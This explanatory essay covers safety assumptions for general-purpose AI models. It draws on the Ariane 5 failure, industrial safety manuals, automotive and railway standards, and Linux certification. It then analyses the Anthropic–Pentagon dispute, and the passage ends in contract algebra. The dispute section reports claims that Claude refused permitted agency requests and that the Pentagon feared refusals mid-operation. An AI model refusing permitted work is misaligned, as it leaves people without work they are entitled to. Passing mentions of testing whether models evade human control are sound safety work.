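# Stating deployment assumptions for a general-purpose AI model sold for open-ended use

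## How components are sold with safety conditions attached

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, sell access to other organisations, which build the models into their own products and processes. Any claim that such a model is safe depends on conditions of use, which engineers call assumptions. A model's answers may be good enough for an office worker who reads each one before acting, but unacceptable in a system that acts on them automatically. Suppliers of pressure sensors, brake controllers and railway signalling equipment have long provided written assumptions with their products. This practice is hard to apply to general-purpose models because customers buy them for uses that nobody has listed in advance.

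### Ariane 5 flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded. This happened about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the launcher's attitude and movement and reports them to the main computer. Its design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the sensors before lift-off and served no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, the engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 kept the feature for commonality. The routine calculated the horizontal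 bias, a quantity related to horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the bias exceeded that limit. The processor reported a failure and shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The back-up unit, with identical hardware and software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position.

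The engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80 per cent and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, whose early trajectory kept the bias within the limit, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to reach it. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, and the assumption was buried so deep in the documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board concluded that such a test, run on the ground with simulated sensor signals, would have exposed the fault.

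This case illustrates most of the terms the subject needs. The *assumption* was that the horizontal bias would stay within the limit for as long as the routine ran. The *guarantee* was that the unit would deliver correct attitude data if the assumption was true. Together they form an *assume-guarantee contract*, which computer scientists also define mathematically. It is an engineering statement, whether or not it is also written into a sales agreement. To *discharge* an assumption is to show with evidence that it is true of a particular deployment. Nobody properly discharged this one, because the engineers relied on a supposed physical limit or safety margin and did not analyse which values the bias might take after lift-off. The assumption was still true on Ariane 4, but it was false on Ariane 5. A guarantee lapses when its assumption is false, so in that sense the unit did not violate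 the contract.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, attributed the Ariane 5 accident to an error in the specification of reused software. The limit on horizontal bias was recorded in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. They argued that it should have been a precondition, a line at the start of the routine stating that the horizontal bias must not exceed a named maximum. They thought a quality team that checked every call against its precondition would probably have caught the mismatch. Their article also promoted Eiffel, a programming language with built-in preconditions, which Meyer's company sold. Ken Garlington criticised the article at length on Usenet as a case for one method and one language. Jézéquel replied that it had been much less ambitious.

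The Board's findings support half of the argument. A visible limit would have given reviewers something to compare with the trajectory, and the Board wanted a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. But reviewers also needed the trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification. Only someone who knows the new rocket can tell whether it stays within a limit the supplier has stated. The recommendations, which ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists in full, therefore cover both. The equipment's restrictions on use must be explicit, reviewers must identify the implicit assumptions in the code and check them against those restrictions, and specifications and test requirements must include trajectory data.

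### Provider, integrator and safety case

In AI, the supplier is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The *integrator* builds the model into its own product or process. EU law calls the integrator a downstream provider when it places that product on the market. For example, if a hospital software firm buys access to a language model and uses it in a tool it sells for summarising patient records, the software firm is the integrator and the firm that trained the model is the provider.

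Both may have to contribute to a *safety case*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The regulator was to set the goals, and the operator, who knows the plant, was to argue how it meets them. The method has critics, and Habli and colleagues, who favour it, concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. They also concede that it can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

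The definition includes the application and the environment because the same machine can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone approaches. A buyer could not tell from a test report on the robot alone which of these measures to take.

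McDermid and colleagues call this kind of work "downstream" safety. Developers of the most advanced models mostly practise "upstream" safety, testing whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon or could evade human control, whatever product it ends up in. These tests are useful because some capabilities are dangerous almost anywhere, but they do not show whether the hospital's summaries are safe to act on. That depends on who reads the summaries, what else they can see and how much time they have, none of which the provider knows.

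### Safety manuals under IEC 61508

Other industries have long faced the same division of knowledge. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems, such as the controls that shut a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. A manufacturer can sell a sensor or controller as a compliant item under the standard without knowing which plant will use it, as long as it also supplies a safety manual.

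The 61508 Association's industry guide, *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), explains why components are sold with safety conditions. The manufacturer knows how its part can fail but has no direct knowledge of the rest of the safety system, the process and its surroundings, or the arrangements for inspection and maintenance. The integrator knows all of these but has typically never seen the part's internal design.

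The manufacturer therefore begins from an assumed application and writes down what the integrator will need:

- the safety functions of the part and the applications for which it is intended
- the ways in which each output can fail, with an estimated rate for each
- limits on temperature, electromagnetic interference and other surroundings
- functions that the customer must not use for safety purposes
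- diagnostics that other equipment must provide
- the tests and maintenance that keep the stated failure rates true.

Software does not wear out, so it needs a different manual, one that focuses on interfaces, the run-time environment and the designers' assumptions. The Association's reason for including these is that a manufacturer cannot know every safety function its software will be used for, or design for endless possible states, so it has to assume some things and must tell the integrator what they are.

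An independent assessor then examines the part, and the standard requires the manufacturer to justify the claims in the manual. Many manufacturers hire a certification body for this, which may be accredited by a national authority. The certificate is optional, but according to the Association, a part that comes with a certificate and no manual does not comply with IEC 61508. The Association also recommends that each certificate include a statement that the part's integrity is conditional on compliance with the manual.

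The integrator does the rest of the work, comparing the conditions with the actual plant and calculating whether the whole safety function reaches the required safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4. The grade applies to the complete chain from sensor to valve. According to a draft of the standard on BSI's website, the document gives no final grade to a part of a safety function. This is sensible, because nobody can classify a part's failures as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. A valve that sticks open, for example, may be harmless in a cooling circuit but lethal in a fuel line.

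If a condition does not hold at integration, the claimed integrity does not carry over to that installation. The integrator can add the missing diagnostics or a redundant channel, rearrange the system, ask the manufacturer for more data, or buy a different component. The Association warns that the integrity figure on a certificate may describe only the best case, and that the same product may not achieve any integrity level in another configuration.

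Suppliers routinely pass safety conditions on to the integrator. *What good is a safety manual*, advice to suppliers from the certifier exida, reserves a place in software manuals for constraints that only the integrator can know and meet. It is not always clear who is responsible for what. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* requirements, which apply to devices that use its industrial communication protocol, leave one timing check and the reaction to its failure to the vendor, the integrator, "or both". The 61508 Association finds the current situation confusing, with manufacturers issuing data under assumptions that do not fit some applications.

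The safety manual is likely to outlast the current edition of the standard, which dates from 2010. IEC (2025) circulated a draft third edition that keeps it as a mandatory annex. Voting on the new text closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Out-of-context elements and application conditions

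Carmakers' suppliers often have to start work before any carmaker has specified the vehicle. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets them develop a part as a Safety Element out of Context. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects a carmaker to set, for instance that a motor controller must cut torque within a given number of milliseconds after a fault. It also writes down what it expects of the surrounding design, for instance that another unit will monitor the supply voltage. It develops the part to these assumptions and gives them to the carmaker with the safety evidence.

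The integrator (the carmaker or a larger supplier) checks the list against the real vehicle and its safety goals. Reviewers independent of the development team examine the work for the more critical functions. A mismatch starts a change procedure in which engineers analyse the effect of the difference and then modify the vehicle, modify the part, or show that the difference does no harm.

McDermid and colleagues are sceptical about how well this works. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A customer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or one or two to drive only the rear wheels. An unwanted burst of torque at a single wheel can pull a car sideways, while the same fault in a motor that drives a whole axle pushes it forwards. A supplier who wants to serve every customer therefore has to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid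 and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design. This evidence comes from a few engineers' experience rather than a survey, but they found the analysis more complex even for a motor with only a handful of possible uses.

In railway signalling, the safety case includes the conditions. The European standard EN 50129 distinguishes three kinds of safety case. The first covers a generic product, such as a device that counts axles to tell whether a stretch of track is clear. The second covers a generic application, such as a type of interlocking, and the third covers a specific application, such as the interlocking at one station. Each contains a list of safety-related application conditions, which are rules for whoever uses the product next, such as a maximum cable length, an inspection interval, or a procedure for resetting the counter after track work.

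The manufacturer writes the first list of conditions, and an independent safety assessor examines it with the rest of the safety case. The engineers at the next level must answer each condition in their own safety case, either by showing that their design fulfils it or by passing it on as a condition of their own. Any conditions left at the end become the railway operator's rules for running or maintaining the line. If nobody can fulfil a condition, the safety argument for that installation is incomplete, and the engineers must redesign or justify the deviation with new analysis before the railway can put the equipment into service. Much of this work is tedious, but it gives every condition a responsible party and a recorded answer, which the assumption about horizontal bias on Ariane 5 lacked.

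### What is different about a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that customers can adapt to many tasks. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developer created without explicitly considering the final system. By that definition it is an out-of-context component, like the motor or the axle counter, but its provider would struggle to fill in even the first line of the same kind of safety manual.

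The manual begins with the part's functions. A level sensor has one, while a language model can draft a letter, write control software or suggest a drug dose, depending on the instruction the customer types. The 61508 Association asks for more detailed instructions for use as a part becomes more flexible and complex. By that rule, a general-purpose model would need a far more detailed manual than a level sensor.

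Specification is also a problem for language models. A rocket's attitude has a correct value at every moment of a flight, and an engineer can measure how far the inertial unit's reading is from it. For most requests to a language model, no document settles the correct output in advance. Providers do publish rules of conduct for their models. McDermid and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of objectives, rules and default behaviours used mainly to guide developers. Such a text is useful for training and for argument, but it does not define a range of permitted values. The provider therefore has trouble stating a guarantee, even before it states the assumptions the guarantee depends on.

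The provider of a general-purpose model also cannot list its failure modes. Habli and colleagues count the tendency of language models to produce false but plausible statements as an open problem for safety-critical uses. Providers look for failures with standard test sets and with red teams, groups of experts who try to make the model misbehave. These methods find failures but don't show that none are left. Conventional safety analysis relies on models of how a fault in one part causes a failure in the next, and McDermid and colleagues know of no comparable science behind the testing of advanced AI. Duplication, the usual remedy, may not help much either. If an integrator uses a second copy of a model to check the first, both can fail for the same reason, as the main and back-up units on Ariane did.

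Finally, the component changes. A certificate under IEC 61508 names the hardware and software versions that the assessor examined, and the Association tells buyers to check that these are the versions on sale. Conventional safety work concentrates on a single decision to deploy and reviews later updates less thoroughly. McDermid and colleagues point out that AI developers work much faster and that users can adapt a model after its release. An integrator who tested a model in March may be running a different one in June under the same name, unless the provider lets them stay on a fixed version. Each change raises the question of whether the earlier evidence still applies.

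Some of these differences are matters of degree. Conventional software has no complete list of failure modes either, and the motor example shows that the method is hard to apply even to a simple part when customers can use it in several ways. These difficulties don't excuse a provider from stating its assumptions. The Ariane case suggests that stating them matters more when a component moves easily between systems, because its limits are then most easily forgotten. In practice, integrators get little of this information. After a trial with a fictional robotics company, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, and that developers of frontier models do not currently make such cases available.

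A provider stating deployment assumptions for a general-purpose model has to decide how much to assume. Suppose it guarantees accurate summaries only of English business documents, and only for staff who compare each summary with the original. An integrator can check whether its own office meets these conditions, but the guarantee excludes most of what customers now buy the model for, which may destroy the value of a general-purpose product. If the provider instead asks only for "appropriate human oversight", it excludes hardly any use, but an integrator doesn't know what evidence would show that it has met this condition. The provider may then be handing over responsibility without giving the integrator anything to check.

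## Whether conditions of use defeat the purpose of a general-purpose model

The objection that narrow assumptions destroy the value of a general-purpose model is a commercial argument, and one very large buyer has acted on it. The argument is weak when a provider only declines to guarantee a use, but much stronger when the provider forbids it.

### The case against narrow assumptions

Some buyers want a general-purpose model because they cannot name its uses in advance. In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the US Department of Defense insisted that once it acquires a technology it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military planners cannot list all their future operations when they sign a contract. The America First Policy Institute,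 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology may create an operational risk even without intending sabotage. A hospital or bank that had built a process around a model could have the same worry.

People also discover valuable uses after a model is released. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI that could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's instructions. Its developers had neither specifically trained it to do this nor expected that it would. A list of approved uses written before release would have left out much of what made the model worth buying. The paper also treats such surprises as a source of risk, so the example is a reason for caution as well as for allowing open-ended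 use.

Competition also matters. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026 that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

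The last argument is that no provider can list every context. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with systems built for one task. Systems that screen job applicants, score credit or vet tenants all support decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model can do those jobs, but it can also write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable material, or computer code, where the concern is security flaws. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power it takes. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at the model end up broad but shallow, and they would regulate particular uses instead. They are writing about regulation, not sales terms, but a single list of assumptions for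 every use would probably be shallow for the same reason.

Their analysis also gives the best reason for narrowing a guarantee, which is that a provider who wants evidence for a claim has to say which task the claim is about. An evaluator of a task-specific system knows what the system is for and which inputs it will receive, and another evaluator can repeat the test. Developers of general-purpose models instead test broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are often only weakly linked to performance on a real task. Habli and colleagues add that safety engineers expect more detailed argument and evidence as a system and its context become more critical, novel and uncertain. A claim covering every possible use would therefore need the most evidence, more than any provider could collect.

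### Assured, unassured and forbidden use

The commercial argument assumes that a customer may not do what the guarantee leaves out. A provider can avoid this by separating two decisions, namely which uses it has evidence for and which uses it will permit. That gives three categories:

- *Assured use* is use covered by a guarantee, as long as the deployment assumptions are true.
- *Unassured use* is use that the terms allow but for which the provider guarantees nothing.
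- *Forbidden use* is use that the terms prohibit.

If a provider guarantees only summaries of English business documents, as in the earlier example, a customer can still use the model to summarize Portuguese emails but must check for itself whether the summaries are good enough. The same terms might also forbid the customer outright to compile secret files on its employees. The narrow guarantee doesn't itself prohibit any use, so a provider could offer it alongside terms that allow every lawful use.

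This answers most of the commercial case. Customers can still use the model in ways they cannot yet name, and when they discover a valuable use, the provider can test it and extend the guarantee. The argument about lost sales is harder to answer, because a rival may claim without evidence that its model is "safe for enterprise use", and a buyer who doesn't ask for evidence may prefer that broader promise to a limited guarantee.

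Medicine has distinguished approved uses from permitted ones for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions on the strength of clinical trials, and doctors may prescribe it for others, which they call off-label use. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that about 21 per cent of the use of common drugs in 2001 was off-label, so narrow approval did not confine those drugs to their approved uses. But it found little or no scientific support for roughly three-quarters of the off-label use. Once people can freely use a product outside its guarantee, the missing evidence may never be collected. Doctors at least have training and a professional duty to the patient, whereas an office worker who pastes a contract into a chat window may not know that the guarantee does not cover it.

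### How buyers, insurers and courts treat unassured use

A large buyer can do its own testing for unassured uses, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Before each new Claude model went into operational use, the Department and outside cloud companies ran security tests and evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with reference results and human answers. Anthropic neither performed nor supervised this work. The Department gathered evidence for its own uses, as a buyer must when the provider guarantees nothing. A software firm with twenty employees is also free to do this testing, but it rarely has the means.

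Insurers have started to treat the technology itself as a reason for caution. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes losses arising from generative AI even if a provider had guaranteed the use. By contrast, some underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling policies in 2025, through a start-up called Armilla, that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Those policies need a measured baseline, which normally exists only for an assured use. Two products are limited evidence, but they suggest that insurers give little weight to permission to use a model.

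Courts have so far left the loss with whoever puts the output to use. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that the system could be wrong and because the journalist had not believed the output. Neither case was decided on a written guarantee for a particular use.

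Unassured use is therefore permitted, but the integrator takes on the risk. This may be fair if the integrator knows which uses are unassured and can test them, but not if it learns that the category exists only after something has gone wrong. A provider that relies on this category should state the limits of its guarantee as clearly as it states its prohibitions.

### How open-ended demand is

The commercial case also rests on the claim that customers use these models for an unlimited range of things. The companies that sell the models have published the largest studies of this. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, using automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the conversations, and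 computer programming for only about 4 per cent. The sample is a poor guide to what integrators build, because it covered consumer accounts and by June 2025 about 73 per cent of messages had nothing to do with paid work.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* offers more direct evidence on that question. The January 2026 edition used a million conversations from Claude's own apps and a million records from its API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model, all from one week in November 2025. A classifier matched each record to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the work done in each occupation. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the conversations in the apps and nearly half of the API traffic. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24 per cent of use in the apps and 32 per cent in the API. In the March 2026 edition, which used data from February,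 the top ten tasks' share of use in the apps had fallen to 19 per cent.

Demand therefore seems to be concentrated in a few broad categories, though the individual tasks within them vary widely. If Anthropic had guaranteed only November's ten most common tasks, the guarantee would not have covered about three-quarters of the use in its apps and two-thirds of its API traffic. A provider that also forbade all other tasks would have had much less to sell.

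An integrator, by contrast, can have quite specific needs even when demand for the model as a whole covers an almost unlimited range of tasks. The hospital software firm from the earlier example needs a guarantee for summarising patient records and perhaps for two or three related functions. The greater concentration of API traffic is consistent with this, though both companies pooled their customers' data and neither study measured how varied the use is within a single product.

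A provider should write assumptions for deployment classes, whose members are alike in their consequences, autonomy and users, rather than for the task categories in these studies. The "writing" category, for example, includes both a birthday message and a letter telling a patient to stop taking a drug. Anthropic's classification treats correcting software errors as a single task, but in one company a programmer reviews each correction and in another an automated system installs it overnight. In an earlier edition of the index, from September 2025, Anthropic found that customers delegated tasks to the model in 77 per cent of API records, compared with about half of the conversations in the apps. A classifier that reads the text of a request usually cannot tell who will rely on the answer or what will happen if it is wrong. Usage studies can help a provider decide which tasks to test first,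 but to define a class, the provider also needs to know about the product around the model.

### Linux in safety-related products

Linux, the free operating system, shows what happens when somebody adds a narrow guarantee to a component already in general use. The licence of its kernel, the core of the system, places no restriction on running the program, but it disclaims all warranties and leaves the entire risk of quality and performance with the user. Linux nevertheless runs most of the world's smartphones and web servers, and Toyota put a Linux-based entertainment system in its 2018 Camry. A failure of that system would not injure anyone, so Toyota could manage without a safety guarantee from the kernel's developers.

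For safety functions such as a warning light for failing brakes, carmakers follow ISO 26262, the road vehicle safety standard, which Linux fits badly. Thousands of people wrote the kernel without following the development process the standard expects, and they change it constantly. In 2019 the Linux Foundation launched the ELISA project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) with Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, Linutronix and Toyota. Its members develop shared methods and tools that help integrators produce evidence and argue that a Linux-based system is safe. Its members say the project cannot make a member's system safe, will not maintain a separate safety version of the kernel, and does not relieve anyone of legal responsibility.

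Red Hat, which sells supported versions of Linux, set out to provide one and began working with the certifier exida in 2021. In 2023 exida certified only the mathematics library, and in May 2025 Red Hat announced certification for its In-Vehicle Operating System. The certificate is for ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four integrity grades in ISO 26262. Engineers often require the highest grade, ASIL D, for braking and steering, so a carmaker could not rely on this certificate alone for those functions. The certificate covers only Red Hat's product, not Linux in general. Red Hat developed the system as a Safety Element out of Context, so the carmaker must still check its assumptions. The product is meant to run safety-related functions and ordinary applications on the same computer, so its safety argument depends heavily on preventing those applications from disturbing the critical functions.

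In 2024, Elektrobit, a German automotive software company, presented a different approach. Its Linux for safety applications relies on a monitor outside Linux to detect when something goes wrong. Engineers then have less to prove about Linux itself, because part of the safety argument moves to a smaller component that they can examine more thoroughly.

The market's acceptance of assured Linux is less certain. General Motors announced in 2022 that it would work with Red Hat to bring the system into its vehicle software platform. This shows that a large carmaker saw value in a limited guarantee, but an announcement is weaker evidence than cars in production. Red Hat also has to compete with QNX, a smaller commercial operating system that offers a stronger guarantee, with versions certified to ASIL D.

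The Linux case shows that a narrow guarantee need not narrow the product. People could still run Linux on a phone after exida certified one version for cars. But a similar guarantee may be hard for a provider of AI models to achieve. Red Hat took about four years to reach the second-lowest grade, even though an operating system, unlike a language model, has functions that engineers can specify, such as keeping one program out of another's memory.

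### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mostly about two forbidden uses, though it looks like a test of whether a restricted model can survive in the market.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during this period. The terms for the Department were looser than the commercial ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they allowed even offensive cyber operations, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these two prohibitions did not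 at first prevent a sale. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

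On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes in early March. On 4 March, after the formal decision, a senior official was still sending Amodei draft contract language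 and telling him that they were very close to agreement.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and has so far won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August the California court ruled largely in its favour. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the definition in the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She added that the Department was free to choose another vendor. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting to keep working productively with the government. Axios expected the government to appeal.

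Anthropic lost under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the ruling completely validated the Pentagon's position, while Anthropic pointed to its victory in California. The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

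The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

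### Forbidden use and assurance in the dispute

On forbidden uses, the dispute supports part of the commercial case. Anthropic had dropped nearly everything the Department objected to, but it still lost the customer over the two remaining prohibitions. Hegseth objected to any vendor setting such prohibitions, so a shorter list would not have satisfied him. A Pentagon official said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a prohibition if the Department telephoned for permission in real time. That offer seems to have made matters worse, and a commander would have had good reason to dislike the arrangement, whatever the merits of the prohibition.

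The Pentagon is an unusual buyer, though. Few customers can threaten a supplier with the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon did far more than take its business elsewhere. Four trade associations, whose members include many government contractors, supported Anthropic in court. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the Department had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a national security finding, and that technology companies would now reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic's models. The California court cited April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer model.

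The dispute is less informative about assurance. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, the Department would have gained permission to use Claude in autonomous weapons but no evidence that Claude was fit for them. Anthropic could in principle have permitted both contested uses without assuring them, leaving the Department to test the model and accept the risk. Amodei's point about reliability, on its own, supports only withholding assurance, since a provider that doubts its product can do a job can decline to guarantee it.

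A prohibition needs a further reason. For the contested uses, the reason is that the people whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake, or whom a surveillance system might watch, are not parties to the contract and have not accepted the risk. Unassured use is a reasonable category when the customer bears most of the consequences or can catch errors in time, but it is harder to defend when strangers bear them and nobody can reverse the harm. The Department answers that elected officials and the law protect those strangers, and that a software company has no mandate to do so. Better test results for Claude would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should decide.

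Part of the appeal ruling concerns the buyer's need for assurance. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the outcome to fears that Claude would be unreliable in operations. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would breach its terms. The Department of War feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found this fear reasonable even without malice on Anthropic's part.

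The evidence for it was thin in places. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that the safeguard in Claude Gov recorded risk scores but could not intervene. It also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

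The buyer's underlying concern was still legitimate, and a provider could address it with a narrow guarantee. The provider could state how often a fixed version of the model refuses tasks that the contract permits, measured on a set of prompts agreed with the customer, and promise not to change that version without notice. Anthropic could have offered this guarantee without giving up either prohibition, and the Department could have checked the stated refusal rate with the evaluations it was already running.

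## Setting how much the contract assumes

A promised refusal rate on an agreed set of prompts covers few situations. If the provider extends the promise to other prompts, other users or products that act on the answers without review, more customers can rely on it, but it becomes harder to keep. The less a contract assumes about the deployment, the wider it is. Computer scientists have worked out the mathematics of such contracts, which shows what a provider gives up by widening one.

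### Satisfaction and refinement

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of subsets of the set of all possible behaviours. The theory leaves open what a behaviour is. For a language model, it could be a complete record of one request, the model's answer and what the user did with it. A contains the behaviours in which the deployment meets the provider's assumptions, and G contains those in which the model does what the provider promised.

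A component *satisfies* the contract if its behaviour in every deployment that meets the assumptions lies in G. If M is the set of behaviours the component can produce, the condition in Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, amounts to

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The promise allows everything the component can do while the assumptions are true. The formula sets no limit on behaviour when the assumptions are false, which is why the inertial unit on Ariane 5 did not violate its contract.

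One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The general definition in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) comes down to two conditions for (A, G) to refine (A′, G′):

A′ ⊆ A and G ∩ A′ ⊆ G′.

The left condition means that every deployment that met the old assumptions also meets the new ones, and the right condition means that the new promise is at least as strong in those deployments. For example, a guarantee of accurate summaries for all business documents refines the same guarantee for English business documents. An integrator that relied on the English guarantee can switch to the broader one without rechecking its deployment.

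Many pairs of contracts have no such order. Suppose a provider offers a strong promise for trained office staff and a weaker one for everybody. Neither contract refines the other, because the one for office staff assumes more and the one for everybody guarantees less. Which contract is better depends on the integrator's product.

### Why widening weakens the guarantee

Take a fixed model with behaviours M. Under assumptions A₁, the strongest promise the provider can truthfully make is M ∩ A₁, the exact set of things the model does in the deployments covered. Suppose the provider widens the assumptions to a larger set, A₂. Then

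A₁ ⊆ A₂ implies M ∩ A₁ ⊆ M ∩ A₂.

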